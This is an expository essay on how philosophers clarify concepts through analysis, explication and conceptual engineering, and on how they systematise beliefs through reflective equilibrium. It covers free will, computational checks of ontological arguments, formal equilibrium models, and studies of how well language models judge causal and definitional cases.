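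Philosophers clarify concepts in three main ways. In conceptual *analysis*, they try to say what people already mean by a word such as "planet", by finding conditions that all planets and nothing else satisfy. In *explication*, Rudolf Carnap's term, they replace a vague concept with an exact one that serves the same purposes, as astronomers did with "planet". In *conceptual engineering*, as PhilPapers' *Conceptual Engineering* describes it, they ask what a word such as "knowledge", "race" or "gender" should mean, instead of what it does mean. Explication overlaps with conceptual engineering because both aim for better concepts, but Carnap wanted them mainly for building theories, whereas conceptual engineers may also want them for changing society.

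### Analysis and its counterexamples

An analysis states necessary and sufficient conditions. Being unmarried is necessary for being a bachelor, because nobody can be a bachelor without it, but it isn't sufficient, because unmarried women aren't bachelors. "Unmarried man" is supposed to be both necessary and sufficient, though people hesitate to call the Pope a bachelor.

The best-known failure of this method is the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, which the woman with the stopped clock seems to refute. Under this definition, a person knows a claim if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. Gettier (1963) argued against the definition in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*. He assumed that people can be justified in believing something false, and that if they are justified in a belief, they are also justified in whatever they correctly deduce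 from it. Suppose that Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he knows neither fact. His conclusion is true and he has good reason to believe it, but he does not seem to know it.

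Smith reasoned from the false belief that Jones would get the job. An obvious repair is to add a fourth condition for knowledge, that the person's grounds contain nothing false. Michael Clark proposed this in the same year.

But suppose a thirsty traveller sees a mirage that looks like water, and there happens to be water under a rock at exactly that spot. The traveller's belief that there is water there is true and reasonable, and the traveller formed it just by looking, without reasoning from any premise, let alone a false one. A defender of the fourth condition could insist that there was a hidden false step ("that shimmer is water"), but then nearly all seeing would involve hidden steps.

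In 1967 Alvin Goldman tried a different repair, requiring that the fact itself cause the belief. On this account the traveller's belief does not count as knowledge, because the water under the rock had nothing to do with what they saw. Neither does Smith's, because the coins in his own pocket played no part in his reasoning. Nine years later Goldman published a counterexample to this kind of account. Henry is driving through a district where, unknown to him, the locals have put up dozens of painted barn fronts. By luck he looks at the one real barn and thinks "that's a barn". The barn causes his belief, but many philosophers deny that he knows it is a barn.

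Perhaps, then, a belief counts as knowledge only if it couldn't easily have been false. Henry's belief could easily have been false, if he had looked a few yards to the left. But a student might reach a theorem by a careful proof with two mistakes that happen to cancel out. The theorem couldn't have been false, since no theorem can, yet the student still doesn't seem to know it. Defenders of the condition reply that the student's *method* could easily have led to a false belief, but this reply requires an account of what counts as the same method.

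Philosophers have continued in this way for sixty years, and some, including Timothy Williamson, have concluded that knowledge has no such analysis. The work hasn't produced a definition, but it has shown fairly precisely which kinds of luck seem to rule out knowledge and what each theory implies about them, which is roughly what an equilibrist would want.

Analysis also faces a more general problem, which C. H. Langford called the paradox of analysis in 1942. Every analysis seems to be either trivial or false. Suppose someone analyses "brother" as "male sibling". If the two expressions mean the same, being told that a brother is a male sibling seems no more informative than being told that a brother is a brother. If they don't, the analysis is wrong.

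The usual reply compares concepts with grammar. English speakers say "big red bus", not "red big bus", but most couldn't state the rule, so they learn something when a linguist tells them that size comes before colour. Similarly, people may use "know" correctly without being able to say what guides them. This reply assumes that people's judgements about cases follow a rule, and that different people follow the same one.

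A 2001 study suggested that they don't, but later researchers failed to reproduce its result. Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich gave students a story about Bob, who thinks his friend Jill drives an American car because she has had a Buick for years. Thieves have stolen the Buick, and Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. About a quarter of the students from Western backgrounds said that Bob really knows that Jill drives an American car, compared with more than half of those from East Asian backgrounds, but the East Asian group had only 23 students. In 2017 Edouard Machery and colleagues reported a much larger study in 23 countries, in which people broadly shared Gettier's judgement. In the barn case, however, several surveys have found that most non-philosophers think Henry does know. A repair designed to handle the barn case therefore has weaker support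 than one designed to handle the coin case.

Even people with similar training disagree about ordinary words. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) and three philosophy graduate students at the same university judged proposed counterexamples to definitions. One definition said that to accuse is "to say someone did something wrong", and the test case was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three of the five raters thought the case refuted the definition, one thought the definition covered it, and one found the definition ambiguous. Across 60 such items, agreement between pairs of raters ranged from 0.10 to 0.38, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement was better than chance, but low enough that a single rule behind everyone's use of "accuse" would probably be hard to find.

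### Explication

Carnap's method can work despite this disagreement, because the new concept doesn't have to match the old one in every case. He set the method out most fully in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). The philosopher first explains informally which use of the old concept (the *explicandum*) is meant, with examples of what clearly falls under it and what clearly doesn't, and then gives explicit rules for a new concept (the *explicatum*) that can replace it for some theoretical purpose.

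One of Carnap's examples is temperature. People start by sorting things into warm and cold, go on to say that one thing is warmer than another, and eventually measure temperature in degrees. Pinder explains how the result meets Carnap's four criteria. The first is similarity to the old concept. When one thing feels warmer than another, it usually has the higher temperature, although a metal railing feels colder than a wooden door at the same temperature. The new concept is also more exact, because thermometers give people a rule for applying it. It is fruitful, which for Carnap meant that people can use it to state many general laws. One of them is the ideal gas law,

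PV = nRT,

where P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, R a constant and T the temperature measured from absolute zero. According to this law, doubling T in a sealed rigid tank doubles the pressure, and nobody could say that using only "warm" and "cold". Finally, the concept is simple, since the rule for using it and the laws about it are both short.

The criteria can conflict, as they do in Carnap's other example. The everyday concept of a fish used to include whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept, which Carnap called *piscis* and which Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, simplifies to "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate". That description also fits sea turtles, so a zoologist would need to add to it. Excluding whales made the new concept less similar to the old one, but it let zoologists make generalisations, for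 instance about gills, that would have been false if whales counted as fish. Carnap thought that considerable differences from the old concept were acceptable, and that simplicity mattered mainly for choosing between candidates that did about equally well on the other criteria.

Carnap also said that the new concept must be more exact than the old one. Brun thinks the *piscis* example shows that it need not be. Even if *piscis* had borderline cases as often as "fish" does, zoologists would still have good reason to prefer it, because it groups animals more usefully. Brun therefore requires only that the new concept be no vaguer than the old.

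A concept may have several good explications. Mathematicians who define numbers as sets can define 2 as {{∅}}, as Ernst Zermelo did, or as {∅, {∅}}, as John von Neumann did, where ∅ is the set with no members. These are different sets, so 2 can't be both, but either definition lets them do arithmetic. On Carnap's view, it would be a mistake to ask which is correct. Explication is therefore an odd fit for people who want philosophy to find true answers, since the concept of temperature is no truer than the concept of warmth. But explication can give them a question that has a true answer, such as what the plate's temperature is.

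### Does explication change the subject?

P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that people who ask philosophical questions usually want to understand the concepts they already have. He thought that giving them scientific concepts instead changes the subject without solving their problem, like handing a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that they wish they understood the human heart.

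Pinder illustrates the objection with a plate that feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Nothing can be both warm and cold, and there seems to be no reason to say that only one of them is mistaken. So it seems that neither the plate nor anything else is warm or cold. If we talk about temperature instead, the puzzle disappears, because a thermometer will show that at least one of them has misjudged the plate. But this doesn't explain what was wrong with the reasoning about warmth or why it was tempting, and Strawson wanted a solution to explain both.

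Carnap answered that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs but too crude for some, and that nobody accuses a bacteriologist who cuts thin slices with a microtome of avoiding the problem of how to use a pocketknife. Patrick Maher, whom Pinder quotes, replied that the bacteriologist's problem was never about the pocketknife, whereas Strawson's problem was about ordinary language. Carnap also thought that many traditional problems were products of vague language, so nothing was lost by dropping them. That may be true of some, but it has to be shown for each one, using the sort of explanation Strawson was asking for.

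Maher has a better defence. A philosopher can keep the old concept, work out the answer to a question about the exact one, and then check whether the same reasoning applies to the original. Carnap's work on confirmation is a good example. Scientists often say that evidence confirms a theory, and Carl Hempel noticed that some natural assumptions about this imply that every statement confirms every other. One version of the argument goes as follows:

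1. The observation that the pavement is wet confirms that the pavement is wet.
2. Evidence that confirms a claim also confirms a bigger theory that implies the claim. So the observation confirms "the pavement is wet and the moon is made of cheese".
3. Evidence that confirms a theory also confirms whatever follows from the theory. So the observation confirms that the moon is made of cheese.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains how Carnap distinguished two meanings of "confirms". P(H) is the probability of a hypothesis H, and P(H | E) is its probability given the evidence E. Evidence confirms H *absolutely* if P(H | E) is above some threshold, such as 0.9. It confirms H *incrementally* if P(H | E) is greater than P(H). A medical test that raises the probability of a rare disease from 1% to 20% confirms the diagnosis incrementally but not absolutely.

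Each step of the argument seems right because it is right in one sense of "confirms," but the second and third steps rely on different senses. The second works only for incremental confirmation, because seeing the wet pavement raises the probability of the combined theory about pavement and cheese but leaves it tiny. The third works only for absolute confirmation. Whatever follows from a probable theory is at least as probable as the theory, but evidence can raise the probability of the whole theory without raising that of the part about cheese.

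This is the kind of diagnosis Strawson demanded, and it concerns the original concept. Strawson could say, perhaps rightly, that the plain English phrases "makes likely" and "makes likelier" would have drawn the distinction just as well. But Carnap himself confused the two meanings in places in the first edition of his book, so plain English evidently doesn't make the difference obvious. Pinder concludes that Strawson's objection is strong against someone who abandons the old concept and claims to have solved a puzzle about it, but much weaker against someone who uses the new concept alongside the old. This difference should matter most to people who think philosophy is for removing confusion, because a confused person needs to see where the confusion came from.

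### Asking what a concept ought to be

Sally Haslanger's work on gender is the standard example of conceptual engineering with a social aim. In a paper published in 2000, Haslanger proposed, roughly, that a woman is someone whom others systematically subordinate because of bodily features they take as signs of a female role in reproduction. This would fail as an analysis of the ordinary word, because it implies that a powerful queen whom nobody subordinates is not a woman. Haslanger was instead trying to create a concept that would help people identify and fight a particular injustice.

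To criticise such a proposal, a philosopher has to ask whether it serves its aim. In 2016 Katharine Jenkins argued that Haslanger's definition leaves out trans women whom other people don't treat as women. Her objection has the form of a counterexample, but it doesn't depend on how most people use the word. She argues that a concept meant to serve justice shouldn't exclude people who have a claim to it.

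It is also unclear whether anyone can carry out the improvements in practice. In *Fixing Language* (2018), Herman Cappelen argues that the meanings of words depend on many facts about history and usage that nobody controls. The astronomers had an official body that could vote on a definition, but there is no such body for "woman" or "freedom". Different aims may also call for different concepts. In *Two Kinds of Conceptual Engineering*, Veit and Browning (2026) separate naturalist from moral conceptual engineering and hold that the two often conflict. For example, a concept of disease that helps biologists classify bodily malfunctions might not be the one that treats patients most fairly.

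### Chatbots and the concept of cause

Judging difficult cases is central to clarification. In *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models*, Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025) used neuron diagrams to test whether language models can do this. David Lewis made these diagrams popular among philosophers who study causation. Each circle represents an event, which happens if the "neuron" fires. An arrow means that one neuron makes another fire, and a line ending in a dot means that one neuron stops another from firing.

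In one famous diagram, neuron C fires and makes D fire, which makes E fire. A also fires and would have made B fire, and B would have made E fire, but C blocks B. The same pattern occurs when one person poisons a victim's coffee and a second person would have done it if the first had not. Nearly everyone says that C caused E, just as the first poisoner caused the death. But on a simple and attractive definition, C causes E if and only if E would not have happened without C. This definition implies that C did not cause E, because without C, nothing would have blocked B, and E would have fired anyway.

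Vervoort and Nikolaev put 25 such diagrams into words, with sentences such as "If C would occur at t1, D would occur at t2". They then asked each model whether the last event happens and what caused it or prevented it. They counted as correct the verdicts in L. A. Paul and Ned Hall's 2013 book on causation where the book discusses the diagram, and relied on their own judgement for the rest. GPT-3.5, which they tested in 2023, identified the causes correctly for only one diagram. The other four models did as follows:

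| Model | What Vervoort and Nikolaev asked for | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023–24) | Causes, with reasoning allowed | 13 | 2 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (2025) | Earliest causes only, in a short answer | 14 | 9 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Earliest causes only, in a short answer | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| o3-mini (2025) | Earliest causes only, in a short answer | 2 | 11 | 12 |

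Newer models have superseded all five, so the scores are weak evidence of what AI can do now. The scores are also hard to compare with each other. The low score of o3-mini may be due to the instruction to leave out its reasoning, though Vervoort and Nikolaev admit they have no compelling explanation. They didn't test people on the same questions, so nobody knows whether a philosopher would score higher or lower than 13 out of 25. GPT-4's answers became much worse on the most complicated diagrams, which had interrupted or crossing paths.

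The study also produced a new definition of cause:

X is a cause of Y if and only if ¬X (ceteris paribus, off-path under max blocking) implies ¬Y.

Here ¬X means that X doesn't happen, and "ceteris paribus" means that events unconnected with X stay as they were. For most neurons this is the same as the simple definition. The extra clause matters when X fires and has more than one line leading out of it. We then suppose that X didn't fire along its shortest route to Y, but on every other route we keep any blocking that really occurred. In the famous diagram, we remove C but keep B blocked. E then doesn't fire, so C is a cause of E. If we remove A instead, E still fires because of D, so A is not a cause.

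The definition also gives a plausible answer in cases like this one. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking, and the ducking caused the survival, but it would be strange to say that the boulder caused the survival. On Vervoort and Nikolaev's definition it didn't, so something can cause one event, which causes a second, without being a cause of the second.

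Vervoort and Nikolaev consider this definition their main theoretical result and say that it covers more diagrams than earlier definitions do. But they found it by trying out definitions on the same 25 diagrams used in the test, and then used it to determine the correct answers, so its success on those diagrams isn't independent evidence that it is right. They acknowledge that it may look ad hoc. At least one other diagram of the same type in Paul and Hall's book might require them to amend the definition. On that diagram, GPT-4 named a cause that the definition leaves out, and since Paul and Hall give no final verdict, it isn't clear whether the model or the definition is wrong. *A criterion for Artificial General Intelligence* (2023) also contains a nearly identical earlier definition.

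People, not chatbots, came up with the definition. Vervoort and Nikolaev looked for one because they wanted a standard for grading the models' answers, which were surprisingly good. So the study is evidence about how well those models judged cases, not about whether a model could have proposed the definition.

### What each step requires of a machine

The work on knowledge, temperature and causation involved similar steps. People collected uses of a word, proposed a definition, looked for counterexamples, chose among repairs, and asked whether the result did what they wanted.

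Language models have an advantage in collecting uses of a word, since they are trained on far more text than anyone could read. But somebody also has to select the relevant uses. When Alfred Tarski defined truth in the 1930s, he was interested in "true" as applied to sentences, not to friends. Making that choice, even by machine, requires knowing what the definition is for. Existing texts are also less helpful for cases that nobody has thought of yet, such as Smith's coins before 1963.

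Proposing a definition can be easy. Drucker and Mahowald's starting definition of a friend was "a person you like who also likes you", and any current model could produce something similar. Defining a concept is much harder when the necessary terms don't exist yet. Nobody could have arrived at the concept of temperature just by studying how people use "warm", because it also took thermometers and laws about gases. Alan Turing had to imagine a new kind of machine to define computation. For definitions like these, an AI system would also have to help build the theory behind them.

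To find counterexamples, a machine must be able to imagine cases and judge which ones succeed. Drucker and Mahowald had one copy of a model propose counterexamples to a definition and another copy revise it, repeatedly, for 20 everyday concepts. Some of the counterexamples were excellent. The model challenged the definition of a game as "an activity done for fun" by describing a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying the game, and all five raters accepted the case. Others failed. The model argued that a rural family's nearest neighbours, two miles away, are not in "close proximity", but the raters replied that two miles can be close in the country.

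The model was worse at judging counterexamples than at producing them. On average the raters accepted 32% of the 60 counterexamples they saw, while Claude Opus 4.5, acting as a judge, accepted 60% of the same ones. In 96 of the 108 disagreements between a rater and the model, the model accepted the counterexample and the rater rejected it. A system that accepts its own objections too readily will revise definitions that didn't need it.

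Something like this seems to have happened in the longest runs, in which three different models took turns for 50 rounds. The definitions grew from 11 words to 95 on average, but their accuracy, again judged by Claude Opus 4.5, stopped improving after the second round. The models mostly added exceptions for special cases. Philosophers do this too, as the history of the fourth condition on knowledge shows, but sometimes they abandon the definition and start from a different idea, as Goldman did with causes. Choosing well among repairs requires some sense of when a definition has become too complicated to be worth saving. This weakness may not be peculiar to machines, since Drucker and Mahowald didn't ask people to play the same game for 50 rounds. It also may not be permanent, since newer models have replaced the ones they used.

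Whether a new concept serves its purpose is easiest to judge in science, where a machine could check which laws people can state with it and how well those laws predict. To judge Haslanger's concept, a machine would have to estimate how people would behave if they adopted the definition, and someone would still have to decide which effects are good. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests that our shared concept of intelligence leaves it partly open whether some AI systems count as intelligent, and that we can settle the matter as the technology develops. A machine could set out the consequences of each choice, but it couldn't discover the right one by studying how people have used the word, because their usage doesn't settle the question.

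## Putting beliefs into a system

Someone can have clear concepts of responsibility and of a law of nature and still find that the two don't fit together. Fitting such concepts together is the other task that people most often assign to philosophers. Sellars (1962), in *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man*, took it to be the aim of the whole subject. He thought philosophers want to see how things of every kind "hang together", including cabbages, kings, numbers, duties and finger snaps.

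Sellars thought that philosophers differ from physicists and historians, who know their own subjects, in keeping an "eye on the whole". He thought the hardest part was combining two pictures of human beings. In the everyday picture, people deliberate, act and deserve praise or blame. In the scientific picture, they are made of invisible particles. Each picture is supposed to be complete, so a philosopher can't just assign them separate subjects.

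Systematisation means arranging many judgements under a few principles that are consistent and account for them. Beliefs are *consistent* if they could all be true together. This is a low standard that even unrelated beliefs can meet, such as "seven is a prime number" and "Lima is in Peru". Beliefs are *coherent* if they also support each other, as when the wet streets, the umbrellas and last night's forecast all suggest that it has been raining. They have *explanatory unity* if a few principles explain many of them, as Newton's law of gravitation explains the tides, the moon's orbit and falling apples. Somebody who thinks that lying, stealing and breaking promises are wrong has consistent beliefs, and probably coherent ones, but may not know what makes all three wrong.

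### Reflective equilibrium

Nelson Goodman described the usual method in the 1950s, when he was asking how anyone could justify rules of reasoning. He thought that rules and particular inferences justify each other through many adjustments, some to the rules and some to the inferences. One possible rule is that whatever holds of the observed members of a group probably holds of the rest. If the first three men to arrive at a party are all third sons, this rule implies that the next man probably is too. Nobody would accept that, so the rule needs amending. In other cases the judgement needs to change. Many people feel that tails is due after a coin has landed heads five times, but they give up the feeling once they understand probability.

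John Rawls applied the method to justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He called its goal *reflective equilibrium*, a state where a person's principles and particular judgements agree after the person has adjusted each to fit the other. Rawls started from considered judgements, the ones people make when they are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. One of his examples is that religious intolerance is unjust. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains, even these judgements were only "provisional fixed points", which a person could give up for a principle that seemed better on reflection.

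In *narrow* reflective equilibrium, people look for principles that match their initial judgements, and change those judgements only slightly. In *wide* reflective equilibrium, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from other fields, such as psychology or economics, so a scientific discovery can change a moral principle. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart 2025) mentions an example from Manuel Cordes. British law used to forbid trying someone again after an acquittal. Once DNA tests could show that an acquitted person was guilty, many people found the results of this principle unacceptable, and lawmakers abandoned it for the most serious crimes.

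### Four claims about free will

Many people find all four of these claims plausible:

1. People are morally responsible for some of their acts.
2. Responsibility for an act requires the ability to do otherwise.
3. Determinism rules out that ability.
4. Determinism is true.

Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. A person can accept or reject each of the four claims, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. Accepting all four is inconsistent, because the last three imply that nobody is responsible for anything. The other fifteen combinations are consistent, as long as we read claims 2 and 3 as being about what is possible. For instance, someone who rejects claim 2 says that a person *could* be responsible without being able to do otherwise, not that anybody is.

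Four of the fifteen combinations involve rejecting one claim, six involve rejecting two, four involve rejecting three, and one involves rejecting all four. Rejecting one claim is enough to restore consistency, so anyone who rejects more needs a further reason. Some people have one, such as Derk Pereboom, who argues that random events in the brain would give people no more of the control that blame requires. He therefore rejects claim 1 without relying on claim 4.

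Rejecting claim 1 means that a murderer deserves no more blame than a landslide. A government could still lock up dangerous people, much as it quarantines people with an infectious disease, but it couldn't say that they deserved it. Nobody would deserve gratitude either. Few people could go on rejecting claim 1 for long after a friend had betrayed them.

Someone who rejects claim 4 has to take a position on physics. Some interpretations of quantum mechanics are deterministic and others aren't, and experiments haven't settled which is right. Brun and colleagues report that Cordes uses an argument of Peter van Inwagen's to show that rejecting determinism can be reasonable in this situation if it makes one's moral beliefs fit together better. It still seems odd to draw conclusions about physics from how we blame people. Rejecting determinism also raises a problem about luck. If nothing determined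 that a thief would decide to steal, then a person with exactly the same past and character might have decided not to, and the difference between them looks like chance.

People who reject claim 3 need an account of ability that is compatible with determinism. On a traditional account, you could have done otherwise if you would have done otherwise had you chosen to. A woman who is terrified of dogs is a problem for this account. She would stroke a dog if she chose to, but her fear makes her unable to choose it, so it is hard to believe that she is able to stroke the dog. Van Inwagen also has a more general argument. If determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and events before we were born. Neither is up to us, so it seems that our acts aren't either.

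If we reject claim 2, we seem unable to explain ordinary excuses. If snow kept you from a funeral, nobody would blame you, apparently because you couldn't have come.

In 1969 Harry Frankfurt published an argument that makes this last option easier to accept. In a common version of his example, Jones is deciding whether to shoot someone. Black wants him to do it and has secretly put a device in his brain. If Jones were about to decide against shooting, the device would make him decide to shoot. But Jones decides to shoot for his own reasons, so the device does nothing. Jones couldn't have done otherwise, yet he seems just as guilty as he would have been without the device. Frankfurt could also explain why the snow excuses you for missing the funeral. The snow is the reason you weren't there, whereas the device isn't the reason Jones fired. So perhaps people are excused only if they acted as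 they did *only because* they couldn't do otherwise.

Defenders of claim 2 reply by asking how the device could tell what Jones was about to decide. Suppose it detects an earlier sign, such as a twitch. If the twitch guarantees the decision, the example assumes that Jones's decision is determined, and someone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility won't agree that he is to blame. If it doesn't, Jones could still have decided differently after the twitch. Philosophers have since devised more elaborate cases to avoid this dilemma, but they disagree about whether any succeeds. Even if Frankfurt was right, replacing "the ability to do otherwise" in claims 2 and 3 with "being the ultimate source of one's acts" makes the four claims inconsistent again.

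So we can use logic to rule out one combination, but not to choose among the others. Their drawbacks come from judgements about landslides, funerals and Jones.

### Checking a system by machine

A student could list the sixteen combinations by hand. Computers are more useful for systems with abstract axioms, where even a great logician can overlook a contradiction. *Computer-Assisted Analysis of the Anderson-Hájek Ontological Controversy*, by Benzmüller, Weber and Woltzenlogel Paleo, is an example of computational metaphysics, a field in which researchers write philosophical arguments in a formal language and use computers to check their logic.

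Early work used Prover9, a program that searches for proofs. In *Steps Toward a Computational Metaphysics*, Fitelson and Zalta (2006) gave it part of Zalta's theory of abstract objects, which covers such things as Platonic forms and possible worlds (complete ways that things could have been). Prover9 proved, among other results, that every possible world is maximal, meaning that for each proposition, either it or its negation is true there. Kirchner and Benzmüller explain that Prover9's language is less expressive than the one in which philosophers naturally state such theories, so translating the theories into it required special techniques.

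Paul Oppenheimer and Zalta later used Prover9 on Anselm's eleventh-century argument that God, the greatest conceivable being, must exist. Their version had three premises, but the program found a proof that needed only one. Critics can see from this proof which premise to attack, though it doesn't show that God exists.

The most striking result concerns an argument for God's existence that Kurt Gödel wrote down in 1970. Like Leibniz, who strongly influenced him, Gödel hoped for an exact metaphysics, as Mühlenbeck and Benzmüller (2026) describe. His argument is about *positive* properties. A godlike being has all of them, and one of Gödel's axioms is that necessary existence is positive. To define necessary existence, he used the idea of a thing's *essence*, a property that implies all the properties the thing has. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo (2016), in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's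 Ontological Argument*, reported that these axioms contradict each other. The reasoning is roughly this:

1. Nothing can be different from itself. So being different from itself implies every property, in the trivial sense that nothing could have it and lack another.
2. Gödel's definition doesn't say that a thing must have its own essence. So being different from itself counts as an essence of everything.
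3. A thing exists necessarily only if each of its essences must belong to something. So if anything existed necessarily, something would be different from itself. Therefore nothing can exist necessarily.
4. But the axioms also imply that any positive property could belong to something. Necessary existence is positive, so something could exist necessarily.

In the mailing-list thread *Odifreddi*, Benzmüller (2022) wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had noticed the contradiction until his team's program, Leo-II, found it. The logician Dana Scott had already avoided it in his version of the argument, which Benzmüller noted changes the definition of essence slightly. Scott required a thing to have its essence, which blocks step 2. In the same thread, the mathematician Timothy Chow called the problem "a minor, fixable bug". That is fair, but anything follows from inconsistent axioms, including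 that there is no God, so the proof established nothing until someone fixed the bug.

Benzmüller and Scott recall in *Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument* that Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo used computers to verify Scott's version in 2014. But that version implies that everything true is necessarily true. If so, nobody could have done otherwise, whatever physicists discover about determinism. Jordan Howard Sobel had found this problem without a computer in the 1980s. Benzmüller mentions in his messages in *Odifreddi* that his team also checked versions by other philosophers that don't have this consequence.

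None of these programs could determine whether "positive" picks out a sensible class of properties. A correct proof also isn't always about the theory the philosopher had in mind. Stanford University's *Computational Metaphysics* describes "artifactual" theorems, which follow from the mathematics used to represent a theory, not from the theory itself. Daniel Kirchner had to find a way to exclude them. *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019) proposes a division of labour that takes account of such limits. A philosopher formalises an argument, a program checks whether the result is valid and consistent, and the philosopher revises the definitions and tries again. This is much like seeking reflective equilibrium with a machine's help, though the philosopher still has to judge which revisions are reasonable.

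### A formula for equilibrium

*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) turns reflective equilibrium into a procedure that a computer can follow. Critics had complained that the method was too vague to assess, and the paper was meant to show that it could be stated exactly, not to automate philosophy.

The model starts with a *dialectical structure*, which consists of a fixed pool of sentences about a subject, their negations, and a list of valid arguments connecting them. A person's *commitments*, C, are the sentences they accept. These can conflict in ways the person hasn't noticed, but they can't include both a sentence and its negation. A *theory*, T, is a consistent set of sentences that serve as principles, and its *content* is everything that follows from them.

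Three measures, each from 0 to 1, determine how good a combination of commitments and theory is. N is the number of sentences in the pool, not counting negations.

- *Account* is 1 − (d/N)². The penalty d goes up by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each sentence in its content about which the person has no view.
- *Systematicity* is 1 − ((p − 1)/c)², where p is the number of principles and c is the number of sentences in the theory's content. It is high when a few principles imply a lot.
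- *Faithfulness* is 1 − (f/N)², where f is the number of initial commitments, C₀, that the person has dropped or reversed.

The overall score is a weighted sum:

Z(C, T | C₀) = α_A · A(C, T) + α_S · S(T) + α_F · F(C | C₀),

where A, S and F are the three measures and the weights α add up to 1. Beisbart and colleagues mostly used 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

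The procedure first finds the theory that scores best with the person's current commitments. It then finds the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Every change raises the score, and there are only finitely many combinations, so the procedure always stops. But it can stop before reaching the best-scoring combination, because it never changes the theory and the commitments at the same time.

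In one example, the pool has seven sentences. The first implies the third, fourth and fifth, while the second implies that the fourth is false. A person starts out accepting sentences two to five, which are inconsistent with each other. The procedure ends with the first sentence as the only principle, and the person gives up the second. This seems right, since the first sentence explains most of what the person already believed.

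Beisbart and colleagues don't discuss free will, but the four claims are few enough to work through their procedure by hand. Suppose someone accepts all four, and the only argument in the pool is that they can't all be true. With the weights above, there are four best theories, each consisting of three of the claims and implying that the remaining one is false. All four score 0.84, so the procedure picks one at random. The person then gives up the claim it rejects, which raises the score to 0.86, and the procedure stops.

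Worse, none of these is the best combination. Keeping just one claim and having no opinion about the others would score 0.94, because the formula gives full marks for systematicity to any theory with a single principle. This combination would score lower than the other four if faithfulness had more than half as much weight as systematicity. The example puts the model at a disadvantage, since no claim in it implies anything interesting by itself. But the formula also can't take account of landslides, funerals or Jones until someone adds sentences about them and specifies which sentences imply which, and that was most of the work of putting the beliefs into a system.

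The model does better in richer cases. Beisbart and colleagues ran 500 simulations on the seven-sentence structure from random starting points, and 95% ended in a state with the highest possible score. In 75% of those, the theory implied all the person's commitments and nothing else, which they call full equilibrium. When they varied the weights instead, the figures were 88% and 65%. A later technical report tested four versions of the model more widely. According to its *Summary*, all four were good at removing inconsistencies, but full equilibria were rather uncommon, and performance often depended heavily on the weights.

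The number of possible positions is also a problem. A reconstruction of one well-known article about trolley cases used 25 sentences. A person can accept each one, deny it or have no view, so an exhaustive search would have to compare about 850 billion sets of commitments at each revision. Faster computers and better search methods would help with this, but not with choosing the weights. Beisbart and colleagues consider whether the method itself requires certain weights, the weights depend on the topic, or each person may set their own, but they don't decide. Argle and Bargle, the characters who argued about holes, agreed on everything except how much a little strangeness should count against a simple theory. The formula would let them express that disagreement in numbers, but it wouldn't resolve it.

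### Several equilibria and a map of them

Rawls accepted that even one person might be able to reach more than one equilibrium. Andreas Freivogel used the formal model to find out how often this happens, in a study that Brun and colleagues summarise. Of the starting points that led to a full equilibrium, about three quarters led to only one. But two simulated people who started with different beliefs, and who each had a single equilibrium, reached the same one only about a quarter of the time. They did move closer together, and the share of pairs with compatible beliefs rose from 7% to 31%.

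In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a different model and found it "surprisingly difficult" for a community to settle on a few equilibria, even though each member always reached one. In later simulations, groups agreed more often when members told each other how they had classified particular cases. The members may have been learning from each other, or just conforming.

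According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, T. M. Scanlon advises people who reach different equilibria to find out where they diverged. One may have started from different judgements, or never considered a principle that persuaded the other. Each can then ask who made the better decision at that point. If neither can find a mistake, Scanlon thinks both may be justified. An equilibrist would be happy with that, but it is less satisfying for someone who wants to know whether Jones is really to blame, because two incompatible answers can't both be true.

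If there are many defensible systems, it would help to know what they are. In *The purpose of philosophical AI will be* (2024), Noichl suggests that AI could contribute most reliably by mapping existing positions so that people can find their way among them. Noichl doubted that models of the time could produce interesting philosophy of their own. Those doubts are less relevant to current models, but the mapping proposal does not depend on them.

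For a pilot study, Noichl collected 1,025 articles on the philosophy of AI. A program picked out phrases that might name a philosophical position. The language model GPT-4o then read each article and recorded the positions discussed in it, with a definition, the passage where the author took a stance, and a score from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour). This produced 6,059 positions. Noichl then mapped the articles, placing them near each other if they covered similar topics and took similar stances. One of the topics is John Searle's Chinese room argument, which is meant to show that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Its supporters and opponents form separate groups close together on the map, and they also differ predictably about whether the mind is a kind of computer.

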